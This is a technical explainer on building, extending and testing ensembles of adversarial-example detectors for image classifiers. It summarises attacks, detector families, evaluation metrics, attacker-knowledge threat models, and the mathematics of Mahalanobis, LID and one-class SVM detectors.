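# Extensible ensembles of adversarial-example detectors: building, extending and testing them

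## Adversarial examples, detectors and what an attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. The input is usually an image. For example, the classifier may label an altered picture of a panda "gibbon", though a person still sees the same panda. An adversarial-example detector works alongside the classifier and tries to recognise such inputs so that the system can refuse them. Every detector so far misses some attacks, and researchers keep publishing new detectors. This is the motivation for an extensible ensemble, which runs several different detectors together and lets new ones be added.

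Most of the research concerns images, and the same few datasets recur. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Measuring a small change

Suppose a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class y. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example for x as a valid image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget, and for which the classifier's top class is not y. The attacker accepts any wrong class in an untargeted attack but wants a particular one in a targeted attack.

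A norm measures the distance between two images by combining thousands of pixel changes into one number. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where vᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the image. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the first two norms, and L∞ is the limit as p grows.

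The choice of norm matters because a budget in one norm implies little about a budget in another. A CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), each between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 0.03 gives an L∞ distance of 0.03, an L2 distance of about 1.7 and an L1 distance of about 92. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 in all three norms. The first change is much smaller than the second in L∞ but much larger in L1.

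Papers also use different units. Some count pixel values from 0 to 255, where ε = 8 is the same as 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to ε of 16 or less out of 255, because people see such changes as slight noise if they see them at all. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, a framework for testing detectors, used L∞ budgets from 0.0315 to 0.5. With a budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so a detection rate at that budget doesn't measure how well a detector catches slight alterations, as a rate at 0.0315 does.

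Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why a change of 0.03 per pixel can matter to a classifier. Much of what a neural network does is close to taking weighted sums. If a sum has n inputs and the weights have average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by εmn. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 0.03, the total moves by about 92 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why classifiers tolerate noise but fail on a much fainter pattern that someone has chosen.

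### Six attacks

Six methods of making adversarial examples are common in tests of detectors. All but the last use the classifier's gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss the most (the loss is the measure of error that training reduces).

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).
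- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that step many times at a smaller size and clips the result after each one, so that no pixel strays more than ε from the original.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, run it, does much the same from a random starting point inside the budget.
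- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the image, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the image that minimises a weighted sum of two terms, its distance from the original and a penalty that falls as the classifier comes to favour the wrong class.
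- Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change only if it brings the classifier closer to an error, so it needs the classifier's output scores and no gradient.

DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where a classifier's confidence tends to be low. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others, and at a high setting the classifier is confident in the wrong class. A detector that checks for low confidence therefore has a fair chance of catching DeepFool examples, but a much smaller chance of catching Carlini-Wagner examples made at a high setting.

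### What a detector adds

A classifier by itself assigns a label to every input. With a detector attached, the system first computes a score for the input, which should be higher for adversarial inputs than for clean ones. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's label.

Feature squeezing, as described in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), runs the classifier on three versions of the image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed by a median filter. Each run produces a list of class probabilities, and the score is the largest L1 distance between any two of the three lists. If the classifier gives "gibbon" 0.95 and "panda" 0.05 on the original, and the reverse on the smoothed copy, the distance between those two lists is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. This is close to the maximum of 2, so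 the system would flag the image at almost any sensible threshold. The method assumes that squeezing destroys an adversarial perturbation but leaves the real content of a picture alone.

Detectors fall into three families according to where they take their evidence.

Some detectors examine the input directly. One method measures statistical regularities of natural photographs that perturbations tend to disturb. Another, MagNet, measures how poorly a network trained on clean images reconstructs the input. Detectors that use an additional network can require substantial computing resources. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that BEYOND, which uses a large separate network to measure how stable an image's features are under small transformations, added 11.91 times the parameters of the ResNet-110 classifier it protected.

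A second family of detectors uses the intermediate numbers that the classifier's hidden layers compute on the way to its answer. These detectors usually record those numbers for clean training images and then measure how far a new input's numbers are from them. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for the shape of each class's cloud of points. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is instead based on how the distances to an input's nearest neighbours are spread. An attacker who knows the method can steer the hidden numbers back towards normal values, and *A Few Large Shifts* counts many detectors of this family as vulnerable to this.

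Detectors in the third family use only the classifier's output, either the class probabilities or the raw scores behind them. They take little computation because they require no extra feature extractor, but *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that they may miss adversarial inputs to which the classifier gives a confident wrong answer. Feature squeezing relies on the classifier's output and so belongs here, though surveys often list it under input transformations because it squeezes the input. The boundaries between families are loose, and when building an ensemble it is more useful to ask what evidence two detectors share than which family each belongs to.

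Detectors in all three families can also be supervised or unsupervised. Supervised detectors learn from both clean inputs and adversarial examples, while unsupervised detectors learn only from clean inputs. A supervised detector is therefore partly fitted to the attacks in its training set, which helps it detect those attacks but may not help it detect others.

### Counting hits and false alarms

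At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs it flags. Careful testers count an altered image as adversarial only if it fools the classifier, since none of the attacks above is certain to succeed within a fixed budget.

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its detection rate and its false-positive rate, so neither rate means much without the other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that when they caught 70% of the adversarial images, they also flagged 40% of the clean ones.

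To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR at every possible threshold and take the area under the curve (AUROC). AUROC equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A second common metric is FPR at 95% TPR, which is the share of clean inputs a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of adversarial inputs.

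A detector's false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate usually looks worse than its AUROC. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, Granese and colleagues found that feature squeezing reached an average AUROC of 92.8% against PGD attacks with an L1 budget. At the threshold that caught 95% of those attacks, it also flagged 25.1% of clean images. AUROC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use in practice, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be usable in a product.

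Even a much lower false positive rate can be too high for a detector to be useful when attacks are rare. For example, if nearly all of a million inputs are benign, a detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would raise about 50,000 false alarms.

| Share of inputs that are adversarial | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
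| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The detector is the same in every row. When 1 in 10,000 inputs is adversarial, a reviewer goes through more than 500 alarms for each real attack. The true share of adversarial inputs varies between systems and jumps when an attack begins, so the bottom row is an assumption. It is still a far more natural assumption for ordinary traffic than the top row.

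Published tests tend to resemble the top row. In its inventors' tests, feature squeezing had a reported accuracy of 99.74% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Half of the images were adversarial, made by attacks that took no account of the detector. If the errors fell evenly on both halves, the FPR would be 0.26%, and at 1 adversarial input in 10,000 fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct. With the same share of adversarial inputs, a detector with 95% TPR would need an FPR of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be correct. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that would be about one false alarm, too few to measure the FPR with any confidence.

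### What makes an ensemble extensible

An ensemble of detectors has a pool of member detectors and a combiner, the rule or trained model that turns their outputs into one decision. It is extensible if its owner can add a newly published detector without rebuilding the rest. In practice this requires a shared output format for the members and a combiner that can take one more input. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, offer a combiner that accepts any existing or future detector whose output can be treated as a probability that the input is adversarial, with no new training data. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, describe their ensemble ENAD, which feeds its members' scores to a small trained model, as open to any set of detectors. Adding a detector is easier than establishing whether the larger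 pool catches more adversarial examples and how many false alarms it raises, which requires testing.

### What the attacker knows

How well a detector works depends heavily on the attacker. Research on detectors usually assumes that the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its architecture and weights, and varies only what the attacker knows about the defence.

At the lowest level of knowledge, the attacker knows nothing about the defence and attacks the classifier alone, which He and colleagues call a static adversary. At the highest level, the attacker knows every member detector, its parameters, the combiner and the threshold, and can search for an input that fools the classifier while keeping the detectors' scores low. An attack designed around the defence is an adaptive attack, and one that targets the classifier and every member together is a joint attack.

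The gap between the two levels can be large. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a defence that retrains an MNIST classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial inputs. The retrained classifier flagged 98.5% of the adversarial examples made to fool the original classifier. When they aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier, it succeeded every time. The defence only raised the average L2 distance from the original image by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

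Between full knowledge and none, an attacker can have more than one kind of partial knowledge. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has no copy of it. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute, and relies on transfer, the tendency of examples made against one model to fool others. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists several studies that observed transfer.

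An extensible ensemble allows another kind of partial knowledge, in which the attacker has an out-of-date version of the defence. Suppose someone obtains a full copy of the pool in spring, and the defender adds a detector in summer. The attacker can still run a joint attack on all the old detectors using their exact parameters, but knows nothing about the new one. The new detector gives some protection against this attacker only if it stops examples made against the old pool. That protection lasts as long as the attacker's copy stays out of date, and the defender has no sure way of telling how long that is.

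Carlini and Wagner point out that a test with partial knowledge is worth running only when the static attack, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence, fails and the full-knowledge attack succeeds. If the static attack succeeds, an attacker with partial knowledge will succeed too, and if the full-knowledge attack fails, so will an attack with less knowledge.

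## Deciding whether the ensemble needs to be extensible

A fixed ensemble is simpler to run than an extensible one. Its owner chooses the members once, tunes the combiner to them and tests the result. The owner of an extensible ensemble has to repeat the tests after each addition. This extra work is worthwhile only if useful new detectors keep arriving and the old pool performs worse without them.

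### How quickly detectors date

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested all ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, using the same method for each. Seven of the detectors had no released code, so they rebuilt those from their descriptions. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against the classifier alone, then redesigned the attack to get past each detector.

Six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had reported, even when the attack took no account of them. Against the redesigned attacks, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner measured protection by how much further, in L2 distance, the attacker had to move an image. Four of the detectors give a sense of the range:

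| Evidence the detector uses | Result against the static attack | Result against the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer values, judged by an added network (CIFAR-10) | Caught 81%, but flagged 28% of clean images | Failed; average distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| How close the last hidden layer's values are to those of training images (MNIST) | Caught the attack | Failed; distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
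| How much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off (MNIST) | Caught 75% | Failed on 98%; distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 |
| The classifier's label after a slight blur (MNIST) | Blurring undid 80% of low-confidence examples | Failed; distance didn't rise |

The detector in the first row had caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack dates from 2016 and is older than most of the ten detectors, so much of their apparent ageing comes from weak initial testing rather than newer attacks.

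Some of the early successes also came from quirks of MNIST. One detector looked for unusual values along the directions in which clean images hardly vary. In MNIST those directions are mostly the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in a clean digit and slightly above zero in an attacked one. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10. The detector in the second row of the table did even worse on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of the adversarial images as more normal than the originals they came from.

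The random-switching detector held up best. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to a badly scaled loss function and replaced it with one that required each example to fool many random versions of the network at once. The new attack got past the detector 98% of the time. It had to change CIFAR-10 images by about five times the usual distance, but people still couldn't see the change. A detector can therefore look sound until someone puts enough work into attacking it.

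The pattern has continued. *A Few Large Shifts* compares several later detectors under Orthogonal-PGD, an adaptive attack that tries to fool the classifier and the detector without letting progress on one undo progress on the other. It reports the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for which the attack either failed to change the label or was detected. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, that share was 0% for four detectors from 2019 to 2021, 13.8% for BEYOND, from 2024, and 33.7% for the paper's own detector. A different attack, aimed directly at the paper's detector's combined score, lowered that share to between 21% and 23%.

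Newer detectors do seem to be better, but an informed attacker still beats them most of the time. This is a good reason to be able to replace a member once somebody breaks it, but a weaker reason to expect the replacement to last. A separate test is needed to find out whether a new member at least surprises an attacker who prepared for the old pool. The classifier also matters a great deal. In the same paper, attaching the detector to a classifier trained on adversarial examples raised the score under the direct attack to about 93%. An owner who fears informed attackers should probably look at the classifier before building a system for adding detectors.

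### New kinds of evidence

New detectors are useful to an ensemble only if some of them measure things that its current members don't. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 do, though not all of them could join the same ensemble.

Two detectors work on single images and suit an ordinary image classifier. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* measures inconsistency between layers. Small networks, trained on clean images, reconstruct the classifier's middle layers from its last hidden layer, and the score is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. A second score applies slight learned transformations to the image and checks whether the output changes more than the hidden values would suggest. The method is based on a measurement across 12 combinations of dataset and model. In 87.5% of attacked images, the disturbance grew between two neighbouring layers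 by more than it normally does under harmless changes such as cropping or noise. The same was true of 3.6% of images with harmless changes.

The other single-image detector, *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), does not use the classifier. It reduces each image to 51 statistics and passes them to a small trained model. Thirty-nine describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel and in which directions, nine describe the balance of coarse and fine detail, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of clean images. Detectors based on the statistics of natural photographs already existed, so FeatureLens adds less that is new to a pool that has one.

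Two of the 2026 detectors need a vision-language model, which relates images to text. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, which adds a sparse autoencoder to such a model. This small network re-expresses the model's hidden values as 64 active features out of a possible 32,768. SAEgis picks the 256 features whose activity rises most on known adversarial images, then flags any image that activates unusually many of them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, instead compare the image with a fixed set of general text prompts, separate from the class names the attacker is trying to confuse. Their detector uses the whole pattern of similarities, including whether the image is similarly close to related prompts and whether the pattern stays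 stable under small changes to the image.

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects adversarial inputs from the power a chip draws while processing them. The classifier runs on a microcontroller, and a resistor on the supply line is used to measure the power draw. A statistical test compares the resulting trace with traces from clean inputs. In 318,400 tests with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms. The reported percentages imply roughly 70,000 clean inputs, so if the measurements were independent, the false positive rate is probably below the 0.01% needed when attacks are rare. However, the method requires physical access to the chip, and the attacker in these tests can send inputs but can't touch the device.

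*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of inputs as a whole differs from clean data. Carlini and Wagner had tried an older test of this kind, maximum mean discrepancy, on the images themselves, and it missed the attack even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Later researchers applied it to the classifier's hidden features. Zhou and colleagues found that this version detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. They say detection drops because the test mainly measures a shift in the average. Adversarial images also differ in how widely their features spread and how much those features move under random noise, so USAD measures both. It detected essentially every adversarial batch of ten images at a budget of 4/255.

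An owner protecting an ordinary classifier on a server could add the first two of these detectors fairly easily. The vision-language detectors would require running a second large model. AdvScan needs different hardware, and USAD gives one answer for a whole batch, which doesn't fit a combiner that expects a score for each image. New evidence keeps appearing, but a given pool can use only part of it.

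### Attacks unlike those the pool was built for

The need for an extensible pool is easiest to measure by comparing a supervised detector's performance on an attack with and without that attack in its training data. *A Few Large Shifts* makes this comparison for two older detectors. On CIFAR-10, a detector that examines an input's nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 91.4% against PGD when its training included PGD, and 63.1% when it didn't. On ImageNet, the AUROC of local intrinsic dimensionality fell from 98.1% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

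The loss of accuracy on unfamiliar attacks varies widely between detectors. Yang and colleagues trained detectors on one attack and tested them on others. One older detector, which compares patterns of active neurons, fell from more than 98% accuracy on matched attacks to about 85% on unmatched ones. FeatureLens, with the best of its three small models, fell from at least 99.5% to between 92% and 98%, depending on the training attack. Unsupervised detectors have no training attacks to overfit, but they also do worse on some attacks than others. The layer-reconstruction score in *A Few Large Shifts* had an AUROC of 99.99% against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, but 85.4% against Square Attack.

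Granese and colleagues, who proposed the combiner that needs no training data, give a theoretical limit on this loss. They adapt a general result about models that face data unlike their training data:

error on the new attack ≤ error on the old attacks + d + labelling term

Both errors count missed attacks and false alarms together. The distance d compares the adversarial images that the old and new attacks produce. It is twice the largest gap, over all sets of images B, between the probability that an old attack produces an image in B and the probability that the new one does. It ranges from 0, when the attacks produce the same images equally often, to 2, when they have no images in common.

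The labelling term measures how much the old and new rules disagree about what counts as adversarial. For example, the old rule might treat a slightly rotated picture as clean, while the new one treats it as an attack. The term is the share of old inputs or the share of new inputs on which the two rules disagree, whichever is smaller.

The bound supports the intuition that a pool should cope with a new attack that closely resembles an old one. If the old error is 5% and d is 0.02, the new error is at most 7%. But an error rate can't exceed 100%, so in this example the bound is uninformative once d reaches 0.95. Real attacks will often differ by more than that. The Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD alter images in different ways and would hardly ever produce the same image, which puts d close to 2. A large d allows a large error but doesn't make one likely. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained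 a detector on Carlini-Wagner examples and found it 99.35% accurate on PGD.

Estimating d also requires examples of the new attack, and an owner who has those can simply run the pool on them and count the errors. The bound treats the detector as fixed, so it doesn't help the owner choose a new member that would reduce the error.

### Retraining one detector instead

An owner could also keep the same detector and update it whenever a new attack appears. But ordinary training takes thousands of examples, and the owner may have only a handful. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried to get round this in *MetaAdvDet* by training a detector to learn from only a few examples.

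The method keeps a master network and a working copy. The copy trains briefly on a few clean images and a few adversarial ones from a single attack. The method then measures the copy's errors on further images from that attack and calculates which way to adjust the weights to reduce them. After doing this for 30 small tasks, it adds up the adjustments, applies them to the master and starts again with a fresh copy. The master gradually reaches weights from which a little training greatly reduces errors. When a new attack appears, the defender runs 20 training steps on whatever examples are available.

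Ma and colleagues trained a detector on nine attacks and tested it on five others, giving it either one or five examples each of clean and adversarial images. They report F1, which combines precision and recall, for recognising clean images. On MNIST, the F1 was 0.987 with one example of each and 0.993 with five. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.685 with one and 0.791 with five, compared with 0.536 and 0.643 for the same kind of network with ordinary training on balanced data.

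The CIFAR-10 results are weaker than they look. If half the test images are clean, a detector that calls every image clean has an F1 of 0.667, so updating on one example gave almost no benefit, though five did help. Ma and colleagues also attacked the master network with full knowledge of it, then let the detector update on one or five of the resulting examples. On CIFAR-10, F1 stayed between 0.548 and 0.633, below that baseline. Each test also started again from the master network and covered only the new attack, so the results don't show whether an updated detector still catches earlier attacks.

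SAEgis, a recent related method, can also adapt from few examples. It uses new adversarial images to re-rank its features, without retraining a network. With ten adversarial images and 800 clean ones, it reached an F1 of about 80%. The ten came from medical pictures and the test images were ordinary photographs, so this result shows adaptation to a new kind of image more than to a new attack.

The SAEgis experiments also let us directly compare updating one detector with combining several. The table shows what share of images altered by M-Attack, a strong recent attack, each arrangement caught. An "old" arrangement chose its features using only an earlier attack, SSA-CWA, while the "updated" one used 100 examples of M-Attack.

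| Test images | One layer, old | One layer, updated | Three layers averaged, old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (NIPS17) | 35% | 95% | 99% |
| Photographs (LLaVA) | 58% | 86% | 99% |
| Medical images | 30% | 79% | 90% |

On every set of images, averaging three layers caught more than updating one layer did, and it needed no examples of the new attack. Most of that came from one early layer, which caught 83% to 98% by itself. The test sets are small, with 100 adversarial images each, and the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Still, the results in the table weaken the case for extensibility as well as retraining, since the three layers were a fixed pool. An owner who starts with varied enough members may not need to add any for some time.

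Retraining makes most sense when what the detector measures still differs between clean images and images from the new attack, and only its weights or threshold are out of date. If the new attack leaves those measurements looking normal, more training examples can't help, and the ensemble needs a member that measures something else.

### When another detector adds nothing

One objection to extensible ensembles is that most new detectors are variations on old ones. Such a detector misses much the same attacks as the existing members, but adds computing time and false alarms. *A Few Large Shifts* and FeatureLens can both be seen as refinements of older ideas, since detectors already examined hidden layers and image statistics in 2017.

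*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* gives the objection some support. On medical images, the early layer alone caught 83 of the 100 images altered by M-Attack. Averaging its score with that of another image-processing layer, which caught 56 alone, reduced the total to 79. Averaging it instead with the layer that passes image information to the language model, which caught only 30 alone, raised the total to 90. The weaker layer helped more, presumably because its evidence overlapped less with the early layer's. These differences amount to a few images in one test, so they illustrate the objection but don't settle it.

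False alarms can do more damage than a few missed attacks. One of the ten detectors from 2017 was a small ensemble that ran a separate test on each of several hidden layers and rejected an image if any test failed. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the first test flagged 37% of clean images and the full series flagged 92%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 40% and 98%. Although the tests all used the same kind of evidence, many of their false alarms were evidently on different images. The objection is strongest in cases like this, when members miss the same attacks but flag different clean images.

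Computing time is easier to predict, because every member normally runs on every input. In Ma and colleagues' timings, their own detector took about 4 milliseconds, a detector that tries several transformations of the image took 69 milliseconds, and one that checks for a secret fingerprint took nearly 2,200. A slow member is hard to justify unless it catches attacks that the others miss. Granese and colleagues see some value in redundancy itself, because they expect a joint attack on several detectors to take more effort, but they left testing this to later work.

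The objection is much weaker when a new detector replaces an old one. USAD and the older batch test both compare the classifier's hidden features with those of clean images, so running both might add little over running one. But USAD works with much smaller batches, so an owner who already tests batches would have good reason to switch to it.

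## Choosing detectors that miss different inputs

An ensemble catches more attacks than its best member only if another member catches some attacks that the best one misses. The more the members' misses overlap, the smaller the gain.

In this invented example, detectors A and B each catch 80 of 100 adversarial images. The table shows three possible amounts of overlap between their misses.

| How the misses fall | Caught by both | Only by A | Only by B | By neither | By at least one |
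|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 96 |
| On the same images | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Never on the same image | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

In the first row, A and B miss images independently, so the chance that both miss a given image is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the second row, B misses exactly the images that A misses. Both detectors have a true positive rate of 80% in every row, so testing them separately can't show which row applies.

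### Measuring the overlap

An owner can fill in the same table for real detectors. The owner first sets the detectors' thresholds so that they all have the same false positive rate on clean images, because a detector with a looser threshold will appear to catch inputs that the others miss. The owner then runs every detector on the same adversarial images, using only images that fool the classifier, and counts how many fall into each column.

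The most useful number to take from the table is the share of A's misses that B catches:

share of A's misses caught by B = caught only by B / (caught only by B + caught by neither)

If the two detectors miss inputs independently, this share is 16/20, or 80%, the same as B's overall detection rate. If they miss the same inputs, it is 0%. If the share is well below B's overall rate, the detectors have weaknesses in common.

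Only A's misses count towards this number, so measuring it takes many images. If A detects 80% of 1,000 adversarial images, it misses 200, and an estimate of 80% for this number has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 100 images, A misses only 20, and the standard error is about 9 points.

It also helps to measure detection separately for each attack. Granese and colleagues trained four small detectors with the same design, all reading the raw scores from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The detectors differed only in the loss function used to generate the PGD examples in their training sets. One of the four detected nothing against a PGD attack with an L1 budget, and the other three did poorly against an FGSM attack with an L∞ budget of 0.5. An average over both attacks would have hidden this difference. The result also means that training can make detectors miss different inputs even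 when they use the same information.

The overlap between detectors should be counted on clean images too. If two detectors each flag 5% of clean images and never flag the same one, together they flag 10%. The ideal partner for detector A catches the adversarial examples A misses and raises false alarms only on clean images that A also flags.

Counting missed images shows whether two detectors miss different ones in a given set. An owner needs to know what each detector computes to judge whether they will also miss different ones among other images.

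### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's hidden values are from those of the nearest class. Let f(x) be the list of values that one hidden layer computes for image x, and let μ_c be the average of those lists over the training images of class c. A covariance matrix S records how much each value varies within a class and which values vary together:

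S = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_yᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

Here N is the number of training images, yᵢ is the class of image xᵢ, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The score is

D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the score, so high values indicate a normal image, whereas without it a higher score is more suspicious.

The matrix S⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. Suppose a layer has two values that vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. An image 10 away from the class average in the first value scores 10²/100 = 1, while an image 10 away in the second scores 10²/1 = 100. Ordinary straight-line distance would treat the two images alike.

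The method assumes that each class's hidden values follow a normal distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such distributions lead to class probabilities of the same form as the classifier's output. This is only suggestive, because other distributions could lead to the same form. They provide better evidence by assigning each image to the class with the smallest distance, which was about as accurate as using the classifier itself.

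*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) gives two reasons for sharing one covariance matrix across classes. With separate matrices, another term in the probability formula would differ between classes, so the distance alone would no longer measure how probable an image is under each class. A single class may also have too few images. A layer with 500 values needs more than 500 images before its covariance matrix can be inverted, and pooling ten classes provides ten times as many.

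Lee and colleagues make two additions. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance and then measure it again, which separates normal and abnormal images better. They also compute the distance at several layers and combine the results using logistic regression, which learns a weight for each layer's score and converts the weighted sum into a probability. They tested these additions by showing a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of house numbers, which are unfamiliar to it but not adversarial. At a 5% false positive rate, the basic method caught 54.5% of them, compared with 96.4% with both additions.

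On Carlini-Wagner examples made from CIFAR-10, the full Mahalanobis detector caught 95.8% and local intrinsic dimensionality caught 82.9% at the same false positive rate. Researchers still use the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026).

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly an image gains neighbours as the search radius grows. If points are spread evenly over a flat surface, doubling a circle's radius quadruples the number of points inside it. If they fill a solid evenly, doubling a ball's radius multiplies the number by eight. The growth therefore gives the number of dimensions, which is 2 for the surface because 4 = 2² and 3 for the solid because 8 = 2³.

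Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, apply this to the data around a single image. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly chosen data point is within distance r of the image, and let F′(r) be the rate at which F grows. The LID is the value that r · F′(r) / F(r) approaches as r shrinks to zero. Nobody knows F exactly, so the detector estimates LID from the image's k nearest neighbours:

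LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, the sum runs from 1 to k, and r_k is the largest distance. In an invented example with k = 4, distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7, while distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 8.5. The estimate is high when the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance.

Ma, Li and colleagues expect adversarial examples to score higher because clean images vary in relatively few ways and so lie close to a surface with few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel and tends to push the image just off that surface. The image's neighbours then come from more than one such surface and together spread over more dimensions.

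They also constructed a case in which simpler measures fail. A normal point and an adversarial point each had 50 nearby neighbours at the same average distance, and the same local density by a standard estimate, but the normal point's LID was 1.53 and the adversarial point's was 4.36. Computing LID doesn't require the whole training set. In their tests, a random batch of 100 images and 20 neighbours was enough to tell adversarial examples from clean ones.

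LID depends only on the ratios between an image's distances to its neighbours, so it would stay the same if they were all twice as far away. The Mahalanobis score depends on distance itself, and doubling an image's displacement from the class average multiplies the score by four. The two detectors therefore measure different things, though they aren't fully independent. An image far from all the training data tends to score high on both, because it is far from the class average and its neighbours tend to be at similar distances.

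### One-class support vector machine

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around clean training data and treats anything outside it as abnormal. Craighero and colleagues built a new version of this detector for their ensemble ENAD. They first whiten the hidden values, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction:

f\*(x) = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (f(x) − μ_c)

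The columns of U are the directions in which the layer's values vary independently of one another, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the variances along those directions. The SVM then computes

O(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−γ ‖f\*(x) − sⱼ‖²) − ρ

Each sⱼ is a support vector, one of the whitened training points that define the SVM's boundary, and αⱼ is its weight. The constant γ controls how quickly a support vector's influence fades with distance, and ρ sets the position of the boundary. O(x) is positive inside the boundary and negative outside, so a low value is suspicious. The setting ν limits the share of training points that may fall outside. Craighero and colleagues chose γ and ν by an automated search for the values that best separated clean from adversarial images in a validation set.

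Whitening raised the detector's AUROC against Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 from 82.6% to 90.2%. Craighero and colleagues point to an earlier conjecture that Mahalanobis distance succeeds because of directions in which clean images hardly vary. Whitening gives the SVM the same advantage.

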